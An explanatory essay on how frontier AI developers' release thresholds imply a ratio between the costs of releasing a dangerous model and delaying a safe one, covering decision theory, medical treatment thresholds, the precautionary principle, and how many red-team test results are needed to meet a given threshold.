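# How assumed loss ratios determine deployment thresholds in frontier AI policies

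## Release decisions and their two possible errors

A frontier AI policy is a published set of rules for when a developer may train, use or release its most capable AI models. Frontier models are general-purpose systems that match or exceed the best in existence, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. A model that helps a chemist design a drug may also help someone make a toxin, and the developer has to decide on release before anyone knows how much harm will follow. The developer can make two errors, releasing a dangerous model or holding back one that is safe enough. How much worse the first error is than the second determines how sure the developer should be that a model is safe before releasing it. Anyone who writes a policy has to make that comparison, but most policies don't state it.

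METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set out their own thresholds. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted twelve published policies. Nine include conditions for halting a planned release, and eight include conditions for halting development.

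Governments have since built on the companies' work. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that companies design the safety practices because they hold much of the expertise, while public bodies check the companies' claims. They add that lawmakers face their own dilemma, since acting too early may entrench rules that don't work and waiting may leave the public exposed.

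A developer applying one of these policies can deploy the model (release it generally), gate it (release it only with added safeguards or only to selected users), or pause (withhold it). According to the summary in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review, the framework of the South Korean company Naver has roughly one tier for each action. Naver deploys and monitors low-risk systems. Where it has identified a risk, it opens the system only to authorised users or withholds it until further safety measures are in place. It does not deploy high-risk systems.

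Developers can also pause long before release. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its strongest model to catch up on safety work, and later wrote that it had lost real competitive ground as a result. At the end of November Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported both pauses in *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026).

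### Four outcomes and the loss ratio

Reduced to two actions and two states of the world, a release decision has four possible outcomes.

| | The model is acceptably safe | The model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Released** | Correct release | Missed danger (false negative) |
| **Held back** | False alarm (false positive) | Correct restraint |

A missed danger is the release of a dangerous model, and a false alarm is the delay or restriction of an acceptably safe one. Gating, which means releasing a model with restrictions and safeguards, falls between full release and withholding. Restricting a safe model usually loses less than shelving it, but a dangerous model may still do some damage despite the safeguards.

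Whether a model is "dangerous" depends on its likely users and society's defences, as well as on its abilities. A model that can help with a weapon is not necessarily dangerous, since the people who would misuse it may never get access to it.

The loss ratio, written *L*, is the cost of a missed danger divided by the cost of a false alarm. Each cost is a difference from what the right action would have cost in the same state of the world:

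*L* = [cost(release, dangerous) − cost(hold back, dangerous)] ÷ [cost(hold back, safe) − cost(release, safe)]

The subtraction matters because holding a model back forfeits benefits even when it is the right decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that holding back any model forfeits benefits worth 2 units, releasing a safe one causes no loss, and releasing a dangerous one does 200 units of harm. The loss from a missed danger is then 200 − 2 = 198, the loss from a false alarm is 2, and their ratio, *L*, is 99. Skipping the subtraction would give 200 / 2 = 100, which is close enough. But if the harm were only 6 units, skipping it would give 3 instead of 2, which could change a decision.

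The loss from a missed danger is the numerator of *L*, so a larger *L* calls for a stricter policy. Some authors invert the fraction, so the judgement expressed here as 99 becomes 1/99. *L* can also be confused with the "expected ratio of false negatives to false positives" that Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) discuss in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Their ratio compares how often the two errors occur, whereas *L* compares the losses they cause. The two normally move in opposite directions, because someone who thinks missed dangers cause very large losses will accept many false alarms for each missed danger avoided.

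### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A policy needs some measurement to determine when the developer should stop deploying freely. Koessler and colleagues wrote when only three companies had published policies, but their account of the options is still useful. They distinguish three kinds of threshold by what each measures, and give each a different role.

A compute threshold is a cutoff for the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26. A major advantage of compute is that developers can forecast it before training starts, but it is a poor guide to danger. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier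 Model Forum, an industry body, points out that better algorithms can produce high-risk systems with less compute, and that a large model may have only harmless abilities. Koessler and colleagues would use compute as a first filter to identify models that need closer examination.

Capability thresholds are more closely tied to the harm. Each is a level of ability that triggers required safeguards, such as being able to give someone with an undergraduate science degree significant help in making a biological weapon. Developers test for these abilities directly. Koessler and colleagues treat capability thresholds as the main trigger for extra safety measures, up to and including a pause.

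A risk threshold is a limit on how probable a given amount of harm may be. Other industries have used such thresholds for decades. Under US aviation guidance, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator regards the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those levels, operators must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they were worth. An AI threshold might limit how much a model's release may increase the probability that criminals use it to cause a given sum in damage.

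### The case for informing without deciding

Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are the best of the three kinds in principle because these thresholds refer to what people care about. They also put different dangers on one scale, so that a company does not guard heavily against cyberattacks while neglecting a worse biological risk. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, once a model is finished, that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

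Risk is hard to estimate because AI has caused few disasters to count. Estimates therefore rely on modelling and expert judgement, which are least reliable for rare and very large events. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might misuse them. A company that must stay under a numerical risk limit also has a reason to produce a low estimate.

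One proposal is to use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, one step before the release decision. A company first states how much risk it would accept. It then builds a risk model, which maps the paths from an ability to a harm, and estimates the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company tests its models against it. The risk estimate is still one consideration among several. If the ability has large benefits, or the company has good reason to distrust its estimates, it might keep a capability threshold that those estimates suggest is too lax.

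Risk thresholds can also inform a release decision directly, as long as they do not determine it. Crossing one might require the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests with outside evaluators. The authors would prefer regulators to set the thresholds, since much of the harm from a bad release would fall on people outside the company.

This scheme still relies on weak estimates, because a capability threshold drawn from a risk model depends on the model's guesses. But the company can debate those guesses early, before a launch date is pressing, and it gets a release test that its staff can run. That seems a reasonable trade-off for 2024. The scheme was also meant to be temporary, with risk thresholds expected to play a larger role as estimates improved.

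### Practice in 2026

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers still mostly use capability thresholds to decide what risk to accept. These thresholds indicate that a harm is possible, but often don't account for how likely it is. The law has helped entrench this practice. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks companies to define risk tiers by capability and makes risk estimates optional, and the California statute also refers to thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

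Companies have somewhat changed how they justify their decisions. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July keeps a table of capability thresholds but also requires regular Risk Reports, which assess the overall level of risk and explain whether the company believes the benefits justify it. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* similarly called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI aspires to develop these documents into safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. Both companies' approaches rely on arguments about risk, which is closer to what Koessler and colleagues wanted than a capability test alone, but neither sets a numerical limit.

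Under Anthropic's old policy, crossing a capability threshold could bring very burdensome safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report the company's view that this gave it an incentive not to declare the threshold crossed. The 2024 paper had attributed this flaw mainly to risk thresholds, but Anthropic's revision showed that capability thresholds have it too. A capability test is harder to skew than a risk estimate, but someone still has to decide whether the result crosses the threshold, and the heavy consequences of saying yes influence that decision.

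The newest proposals return to simple measurement. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested industry-wide limits on development, with perplexity as the shared metric (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A week later, the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits on how capable AI becomes, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Like compute, perplexity is a single figure that rivals could compare, but it has much the same weakness. Pachocki said he did not know what abilities would appear at the next levels, and that current tests might not be looking for them, according to 凤凰网.

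### How a capability threshold trades one error for the other

Companies still base most release decisions on capability thresholds, and they seldom state the losses they would expect from a wrong decision. A company can write "no release above this level of biological skill" without saying how much would be lost by a delay or how bad an attack would be, but its choice of level still implies a judgment about how those losses compare.

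Suppose a company scores future models from 0 to 100 on a hypothetical test of biological skill. Two of the models are dangerous and score 62 and 85. The rest are safe, and three of them score 61, 66 and 70, while the others score below 60. If the company holds back every model above 80, it stops one dangerous model, misses the other and delays no safe ones. If it lowers the threshold to 60, it stops both dangerous models but delays three safe ones, so it has one fewer missed danger and three more false alarms. A company that weighs losses consistently should choose the lower threshold only if the loss from a missed danger is at least three times the loss from a false alarm, and the higher threshold only if it is at most three times as large. Real developers don't know in advance which models are dangerous, so they have to make the same trade-off using the expected number of each error.

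The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes companies' risk thresholds as "often implicit". They are visible in what companies do when a model crosses a line, which is to restrict access, monitor more closely, or delay. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that scored company policies, gave this definition only partial credit, in part because OpenAI does not explicitly tie its capability thresholds to it. Readers can learn from the definition roughly how large a missed danger might be, but not how many needless delays the company would accept to avoid one.

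A policy that doesn't state how it weighs false alarms against missed dangers may err in either direction, so readers can't assume it leans towards caution. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies may set their thresholds too strictly, and so produce false alarms, if they ask only whether a harm is possible and ignore how likely it is. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often miss dangers because they leave out the safety margin that the EU code requires to allow for tests that understate a model's abilities and for safeguards that fail. A single policy can have both faults, and readers can't tell from its wording which is larger.

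Some regulators in other fields have put part of this weighing into a formula. The Dutch nuclear limit, which Koessler and colleagues cite, allows an accident that kills 10 × *N* people a yearly probability of at most 10^-5 ÷ *N*². The limit is 1 in 100,000 for ten deaths and 1 in 10 million for a hundred, so an accident with ten times the deaths must be a hundred times less likely. The rule in effect treats the larger accident as a hundred times as bad, an explicit assumption that people can dispute as too cautious or not cautious enough. The formula does not state the other half of the loss ratio, which is the loss from keeping a safe reactor shut. That loss enters only through the choice of 10^-5 as the starting point.

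## How a ratio of costs becomes a probability threshold

A decision maker who has estimated the losses from a missed danger and from a false alarm can calculate how probable danger must be before holding back becomes the better choice. The calculation assumes that the decision maker wants to minimize expected loss, which is the average of the possible losses, weighted by their probabilities.

Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous. The two actions then have these expected costs:

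Releasing: *p* × cost(release, dangerous) + (1 − *p*) × cost(release, safe)

Holding back: *p* × cost(hold back, dangerous) + (1 − *p*) × cost(hold back, safe)

Holding back is better when releasing has the higher expected cost. Collecting the "dangerous" terms on one side and the "safe" terms on the other turns that condition into:

*p* × [cost(release, dangerous) − cost(hold back, dangerous)] > (1 − *p*) × [cost(hold back, safe) − cost(release, safe)]

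The left-hand bracket is the loss from a missed danger and the right-hand bracket is the loss from a false alarm. Dividing both sides by the loss from a false alarm leaves *p* × *L* > 1 − *p*, which is the same as *p* > 1/(1 + *L*). The probability threshold, written *p*\*, is therefore:

*p*\* = 1 ÷ (1 + *L*)

The developer should release only if the odds of danger are no higher than 1 to *L*. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the rule for AI models in terms of odds.

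A shorter derivation sets the cost of each correct action to zero. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses it for donated kidneys, which hospitals normally offer to patients in a fixed sequence. Wrongly keeping a kidney in the sequence costs 1 unit, and wrongly taking it out costs β units. If *p* is the probability that the kidney belongs in the sequence, keeping it there has an expected cost of 1 − *p* and taking it out has an expected cost of β*p*. These are equal when *p* is 1/(1 + β). The paper's main results use a β of 0.5, so a kidney stays in the sequence only if *p* is at least two thirds.

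The short form still needs the subtraction built into the definition of *L*. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) quotes estimates of the costs of diagnosing lead poisoning. A missed case costs $6,159 and a correctly diagnosed one $4,361, while a false diagnosis costs $168 and a correct all-clear $63. Missing a case therefore costs $1,798 more than diagnosing it, and a false diagnosis costs $105 more than a correct all-clear, which makes the ratio about 17 and the threshold 5.5%. Dividing $6,159 by $168 would give a ratio of 37 and a threshold of 2.7%, about half the correct figure. The error is large because lead poisoning is expensive even when it is correctly diagnosed.

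### The treatment threshold in medicine

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this formula into medicine in 1975, in an article on when to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives their original rule, which is that the doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating one who does not. In a release decision, holding back replaces treatment and danger replaces disease, so *B*/*H* is the loss ratio.

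*A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, by Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, lists the model's assumptions: the patient has one illness or none, an effective treatment exists, and the benefit and cost of treatment are both finite. Release decisions fit these assumptions loosely, because holding back a release may not prevent the harm and the worst harm may have no obvious limit. Developers also have options besides release and delay, just as doctors have options besides treating and not treating. Pauker and Kassirer's later article, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), added the option of ordering a test, which produced two thresholds, one for testing and one for treating without a test.

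Doctors have not used the model much. Djulbegovic and colleagues attribute this to its thresholds, which have usually seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors apply. They suspect that people have sometimes misapplied the model, and one of the mistakes they describe is also easy to make with AI.

### Thresholds for different loss ratios

| Loss ratio *L* | Threshold *p*\* | As a chance |
|---|---|---|
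| 1 | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 1 in 11 |
| 100 | 0.99% | 1 in 101 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,001 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1 in 10,001 |

Once *L* is above about 10, the threshold is close to 1/*L*. Someone who underestimates *L* by a factor of ten will therefore tolerate about ten times too much risk.

In an invented example, a needless delay costs $5 billion and a missed danger costs $500 billion, each measured against the right action. *L* is 100, so the threshold is about 1%. If the model has a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, the expected loss is $2.5 billion for releasing it and almost $5 billion for holding it back, so the developer should release it. At a 2% chance, the expected loss is $10 billion for releasing it and $4.9 billion for holding it back, so the developer should hold it back even though they are 98% sure it is safe.

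Only the ratio affects the threshold. A $50 million delay and a $5 billion disaster would also give about 1%.

### Harms of different sizes

A dangerous model might cause a little damage or a great deal, so a single figure for the loss from a missed danger is a simplification. In a footnote to *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956) stated the general rule for choosing between two actions. For each possible state of the world, he multiplies the difference in value between the actions by the probability of that state, then adds up the results. The sign of the total determines the choice.

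The table below applies the rule to a model with four possible outcomes, again with invented figures. A negative loss means releasing is better than holding back.

| Outcome of release | Probability | Loss from releasing instead of holding back | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 98% | −$5 billion | −$4.9 billion |
| Moderate harm | 1.9% | $20 billion | $0.38 billion |
| Severe harm | 0.09% | $500 billion | $0.45 billion |
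| Extreme harm | 0.01% | $50 trillion | $5 billion |

The total is a loss of $0.93 billion, so the developer should not deploy. Nearly all of the expected harm comes from an outcome with a 1 in 10,000 chance.

The two-state formula gives the same answer if the loss from a missed danger is the average over the three harmful outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. That average is about $290 billion, so *L* is 58 and the threshold is 1.7%, just below the 2% chance of some harm. But *L* now depends on the mix of harms. If tests ruled out the extreme outcome, the chance of some harm would barely change, but *L* would fall to about 8 and the threshold would rise to about 11%, so the developer should release. A policy with one fixed ratio for every kind of danger would leave the threshold unchanged.

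Djulbegovic and colleagues describe the mistake of counting the same uncertainty twice. Doctors diagnose a recurrent blood clot only when a scan shows a new clot, so the "disease" is the event that the treatment is meant to prevent. A doctor who includes the chance of a clot in both the probability of disease and the estimated harm of the disease will get the calculation wrong. To avoid this, Djulbegovic and colleagues treat the patient's predisposition to clots as certain and ask how probable a new clot must be to justify the risk of bleeding from the drugs.

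"Dangerous" can be just as ambiguous for an AI model. A developer might estimate a 10% chance that a model has some ability, and a 10% chance that the ability, if released, leads to a $500 billion attack. A needless delay again costs $5 billion. If "dangerous" means that an attack will follow, the probability of danger is 1% and the threshold is 0.99%. If it means that the model has the ability, the probability is 10%, but the average loss is only about $45 billion, so the threshold is 9.9%. Both definitions narrowly favour holding the model back. A developer that compared the 1% probability with the 9.9% threshold would release it, because it would have counted the chance that the ability leads to an attack twice, once in the probability and once in the average loss. Capability thresholds invite this error because they define danger as having the ability, while most people think of danger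 as the attack.

### Aversion to risk

Dollar amounts may understate how bad a very large loss is. If a society regards losing $500 billion as 300 times as bad as losing $5 billion, rather than 100 times, its threshold falls from 1% to about 0.3%. Felder and Mayrhofer (2014) reach the same result for medicine in *Risk Preferences*. A patient who dislikes risk should accept treatment at a lower probability of disease than a risk-neutral patient, because effective treatment prevents the worst outcome, an untreated illness.

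The laboratory experiment in *Patient Preferences and Treatment Thresholds under Diagnostic Risk* gives some idea of the size of the effect. People indifferent to risk would have had a threshold of 50%, but the participants' average was 29.3%, which is equivalent to raising *L* from 1 to 2.4 in the formula. This increase is small compared with the range in the table of thresholds, though the experiment did not involve anything like a catastrophe.

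Aversion to risk can also favour release. *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* (Sevim and Felder, 2022) contrasts a patient who may be ill with one who is certainly ill but whose treatment may fail. Treatment narrows the range of outcomes for the first patient, which makes a cautious person more willing to treat, but widens it for the second, which makes them less willing. A developer deciding whether to delay release is closer to the second case if the effects of delay are uncertain, for instance because a rival with weaker safeguards might release first.

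The same pattern holds for ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing which probability is correct. Suppose one team of experts puts the chance of danger at 0.2%, another puts it at 3%, and the developer's threshold is 1%. An ambiguity-averse developer might hold back even if its weighted average of the two estimates were slightly below 1%, because the expected loss from releasing varies much more between the estimates than the expected loss from delay. If *L* has already been raised to reflect such worries, adjusting the threshold for them separately would count them twice.

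### Inferring the ratio from a decision

The formula can also be reversed, so a threshold of *p*\* implies a loss ratio of (1 − *p*\*)/*p*\*. As *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains, a doctor who treats whenever the risk of disease is 5% or more is in effect judging an untreated disease to be 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

A single decision reveals less about *L* than a stated threshold does, because it shows only whether the probability was above or below the decision maker's threshold. Holding back a model at probability *p* implies that *L* is at least (1 − *p*)/*p*, and releasing it implies that *L* is at most that. A developer that held back one model at 5% and released another at 2% has acted as if *L* were between 19 and 49, provided the losses at stake were similar. If it held back at 1% and released at 5%, *L* would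 have to be at least 99 and at most 19, which is impossible, so either the developer was inconsistent or the two decisions differed in some other way.

A developer may have had options other than full release or no release. It might have declined to release a model generally but given it to selected customers, and adding safeguards or waiting would also change the threshold. Outsiders may also be wrong about the probability the developer used. A release that looks reckless to someone who puts the danger at 5% could be consistent with a very high *L* if the developer put it at 0.01%.

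Kaivanto and Steel show that the same cutoff for statistical significance can imply that false positives are worse in one field and false negatives are worse in another, depending on how likely real effects are. Many scientific fields call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. They calculate that, for a fairly sensitive test, this cutoff is best only if the odds against a real effect, multiplied by the cost of a false positive relative to that of a false negative, equal 3.63. If an effect is as likely as not, the cutoff implies that false positives are 3.6 times as costly as false negatives. If the odds are ten to one against an effect, it implies that false negatives are nearly three times as costly as false positives.

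Scientists may also keep a cutoff out of convenience or habit. Kaivanto and Steel therefore treat implied values as the ones that would justify a threshold, not necessarily as anyone's actual motive. This reading is sensible for AI policies too, since a company may have copied its threshold from a competitor.

Competition makes releases especially hard to interpret. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence in which a catastrophe would hit every competitor. Because the loss appears in all of their payoffs, it cancels out when each decides how soon to deploy, and a larger catastrophe does not slow the race. A developer in that position might dread the catastrophe and still release, because it expects the same outcome if it waits. Its decision would imply a low *L*, but only because waiting would prevent so little harm.

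### Rudner, Jeffrey and who should judge the costs

Philosophers were arguing about this link between costs and evidence two decades before Pauker and Kassirer's article. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, started from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner's example was that we should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before accepting that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever framed the question that way.

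Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists should report probabilities and let others decide what to do. He argued that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has probability *p* is accepting another hypothesis, that its probability is *p*, and so still makes a value judgement.

Jeffrey defended the reply anyway. A scientist who accepts that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus can't know whether a doctor will give it to children or a vet will give it to pet monkeys. The evidence might be good enough for the monkeys and not for the children, so no single decision to accept the hypothesis can suit both. Always using the strictest standard would be wrong for the monkeys. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should give the doctor and the vet the same probability and let each weigh the consequences of a mistake. He answered Rudner's regress by saying that scientists need not accept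 hypotheses about probabilities either, though he admitted that this was one of the most serious difficulties for his view.

Jeffrey's division of labour suits AI releases fairly well. A company may use the same test results to decide whether to let employees use a model, to sell access to it, or to publish it for anyone to download, and a mistake would be much worse in some of these cases than in others. A testing team that reports only "safe" or "not dangerous" has settled on one loss ratio for all of them, probably without saying so. If the team reports a probability instead, the company or a regulator can supply the ratio.

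But Rudner's point still applies, because testers have to decide which dangers to look for and when to stop looking, and their estimate of the probability depends on those choices. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that Rudner's conclusion holds for scientists who advise governments, because they have to put their findings into a form that policy makers can use. Asking for probabilities makes the largest value judgement explicit, but testers still have to make smaller ones.

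### Infinite losses and the strong precautionary principle

As *L* grows, *p*\* approaches zero. If a missed danger would be infinitely bad, the threshold is zero, and the developer should hold back any model that has a chance of being dangerous. More testing cannot change this, because no finite amount of evidence can reduce the probability of danger to zero. For example, if the odds of danger start at 1 to 100 and evidence cuts them a millionfold, they are still 1 to 100 million.

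The strong form of the precautionary principle has this effect because it gives avoiding catastrophe priority over every other benefit, and so prohibits release for as long as a catastrophe remains possible. Versions of the principle have appeared in international treaties since the 1980s. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) gives their common core: when an activity can lead to catastrophe, people should take measures to prevent it even if science has not fully established the causal link. That wording is compatible with a large but finite *L*.

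*Risky Business* defends the principle by arguing that a ruined system cannot recover, so the ordinary weighing of gains and losses does not work when ruin is possible. The principle does not rule out crossing a road, because the worst result is terrible for one person but is not a catastrophe. Human extinction would be ruin in this sense. The legal paper *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that AI could in theory call for precautionary regulation because scientists still disagree about whether it could cause human extinction.

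Another defence draws on an argument by Grant and Quiggin, quoted in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026), about choosing between a well-understood option and one full of unknowns. If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis limited to the known risks will make the less understood option look better than it is. This is a good reason to be wary of releasing a new kind of model, but a developer could account for it by raising its estimate of *p* or *L*, without assuming an infinite loss.

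An infinite loss, taken literally, makes decisions impossible. Withholding a model might also lead to catastrophe, for instance if it would have helped to stop a pandemic. Deploying and withholding then both have an infinite expected loss, and the formula can't rank them. It also can't distinguish a one in ten chance of catastrophe from a one in a billion chance, since the expected loss is infinite in both cases.

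Bartha and DesRoches offer a way around this in *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities*. A lexical ranking orders options by their chance of catastrophe and uses ordinary losses only to break ties, so a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe is now better than a one-in-ten chance. Steel and Bartha, in *Trade-offs and the precautionary principle* (2023), extend the approach to dividing resources among several possible catastrophes, a problem that critics had said the principle could not handle.

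*A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* (Stefánsson, 2024) describes the model as keeping every axiom of standard expected-utility theory except continuity. Under continuity, a small enough chance of a terrible outcome can be worth taking for a better ordinary one. Rejecting continuity means insisting that *p*\* is zero. Stefánsson argues that any lexical version of the principle has one of three faults: it permits circular preferences, it leads to paralysis, or it gives extreme importance to the smallest possible difference in value. As an example of the last fault, if catastrophe begins at a million deaths, a difference of one death at that line would outweigh any ordinary benefit.

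A decision maker who ignores probabilities can reach a similar policy without assuming infinite losses. The statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. With the $5 billion delay and the $500 billion disaster, it would require holding the model back even if the chance of disaster were one in a trillion. Jeffrey objected that the rule treats nature as an opponent who brings about what we fear. He allowed that extreme caution is sometimes right, but said nobody had explained when.

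The argument from ruin is strongest as a case for a very large *L*. A society that considered extinction ten million times as bad as a needless delay would hold back any model with more than about a one in ten million chance of causing extinction. That standard is severe, but enough evidence could in principle show that a model meets it, which is not true of a threshold of zero.

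## How the threshold becomes a standard of evidence for safety tests

Whether a model meets a probability threshold depends on how probable danger seemed before the tests and on how far the results should change that estimate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, combines the two. In terms of odds, it is:

posterior odds of danger = prior odds of danger × likelihood ratio

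The prior odds are the odds that the model is dangerous before counting a given test result, and the posterior odds are the odds after counting it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is safe. If a dangerous model would pass a test one time in ten and a safe model nine times in ten, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1/9 and divides the odds of danger by nine.

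The developer should release only if the posterior odds are no higher than 1/*L*. Dividing by the prior odds gives the strength of evidence that the tests must supply:

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 ÷ (*L* × prior odds)

Suppose *L* is 100. If the prior chance of danger was 50%, the tests must produce a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or less. If it was 10% (odds of 1 to 9), a ratio of 0.09 is enough. If it was already below about 1%, the developer could release the model without testing, and a test is useful only if a bad result could change that decision.

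Only the product of *L* and the prior odds matters, so a tenfold disagreement about the prior odds has the same effect as a tenfold disagreement about the losses. A company can therefore accept a very high *L* in public and still set itself an easy test by assuming its models are probably safe.

### Clean results and rare harms

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* applies this rule to red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful responses. In the simplest case they use a fixed set of prompts and the model gives no harmful response to any of them. The paper assumes that a dangerous model responds harmfully to a fraction *h* of such prompts and that a safe model does so half as often. If the *n* prompts are independent, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is:

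[(1 − *h*) ÷ (1 − *h*/2)]^*n*

When *L* is 100 and the prior odds are even, this has to fall to 0.01. The number of prompts needed depends heavily on how rare the harm is.

| Harm rate of the dangerous model | Clean prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight public test suites that the paper reviews has 2,100 prompts, enough for only the top row. The bottom row requires more than 100,000 prompts, which the paper assumes is the most a developer could feasibly run.

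Clean results are weak evidence about rare harms because a dangerous model would usually produce them too. AdvBench, a widely used suite, has 520 prompts. If a dangerous model fails on 1 prompt in 10,000, it has a 95% chance of passing all 520, and a model half as harmful has a 97% chance. The likelihood ratio is about 0.97, so a clean result barely changes the odds between the two. After 520 clean prompts, a developer can still report with 95% confidence that the harm rate on prompts of that kind is below 1 in 174. That limit is useful for common harms but is far above 1 in 10,000.

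The loss ratio affects the size of the test much less than the rarity of the harm does. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, raising *L* from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the number of prompts, to 1,829, because each clean prompt multiplies the odds of danger by the same factor. If the harm is a hundred times rarer, the test needs about a hundred times as many prompts.

The harm rates in the table are assumptions. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ordinary ChatGPT conversations and found rates of roughly 1 to 100 per 100,000 turns. By those figures, an assumed rate of 1 in 100 is much too high for everyday use. It may be about right for prompts written to provoke harm, since a harm rate depends on the prompts and the scoring as well as the model.

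Williams and colleagues also tried a different test, in which they removed the last response from real conversations with an older model and had the new model write a replacement. The predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the rates after release, though for one behaviour of GPT-5.4 the prediction was 21 times too low. This method also has too little data to measure very rare harms. As the researchers point out, a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million.

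Skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence of safety than a longer list of prompts. In an invented example from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 1/9, and three independent failures bring it to about 0.001, well below the 0.01 required. If the harm rate were 1 in 1,000, a fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts to match a single campaign. But a campaign counts as one trial however many prompts the attackers send, because each prompt builds on the last. And if the attackers also succeed against 90% of safe models, their failure is no evidence of safety. Developers have to test a campaign on a model they already know is dangerous to learn how good it is, and few publish the result.

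Testers can also steer a model towards harmful text as it generates a response. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses this technique to calculate a minimum probability of harmful output. With ordinary sampling, that minimum is usually zero because no harmful output appears in the sample.

### Defining a safe model

The paper sets the safe model's harm rate at half the dangerous model's because safety reports commonly claim a 50% reduction. As a result, a safe model with a harm rate of 0.5% would fail between four and five times in 915 prompts on average and have only about a 1% chance of no failures. A developer that required no failures in 915 prompts would hold back about 99% of the models it considers safe.

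| Harm rate of the safe model | Clean prompts needed | Chance that the safe model gets a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (half the dangerous model's) | 915 | 1% |
| 0.1% (a tenth) | 509 | 60% |
| 0.01% (a hundredth) | 463 | 95% |
| Zero | 459 | 100% |

The table keeps the dangerous model's harm rate at 1%, *L* at 100 and the prior odds even.

A developer that wants to tell a 1% harm rate from a 0.5% one should run a longer test and allow some failures. With 3,000 prompts, up to 15 failures would give a likelihood ratio just below 0.01. A safe model would pass that test a little more than half the time, and a dangerous one about 0.2% of the time.

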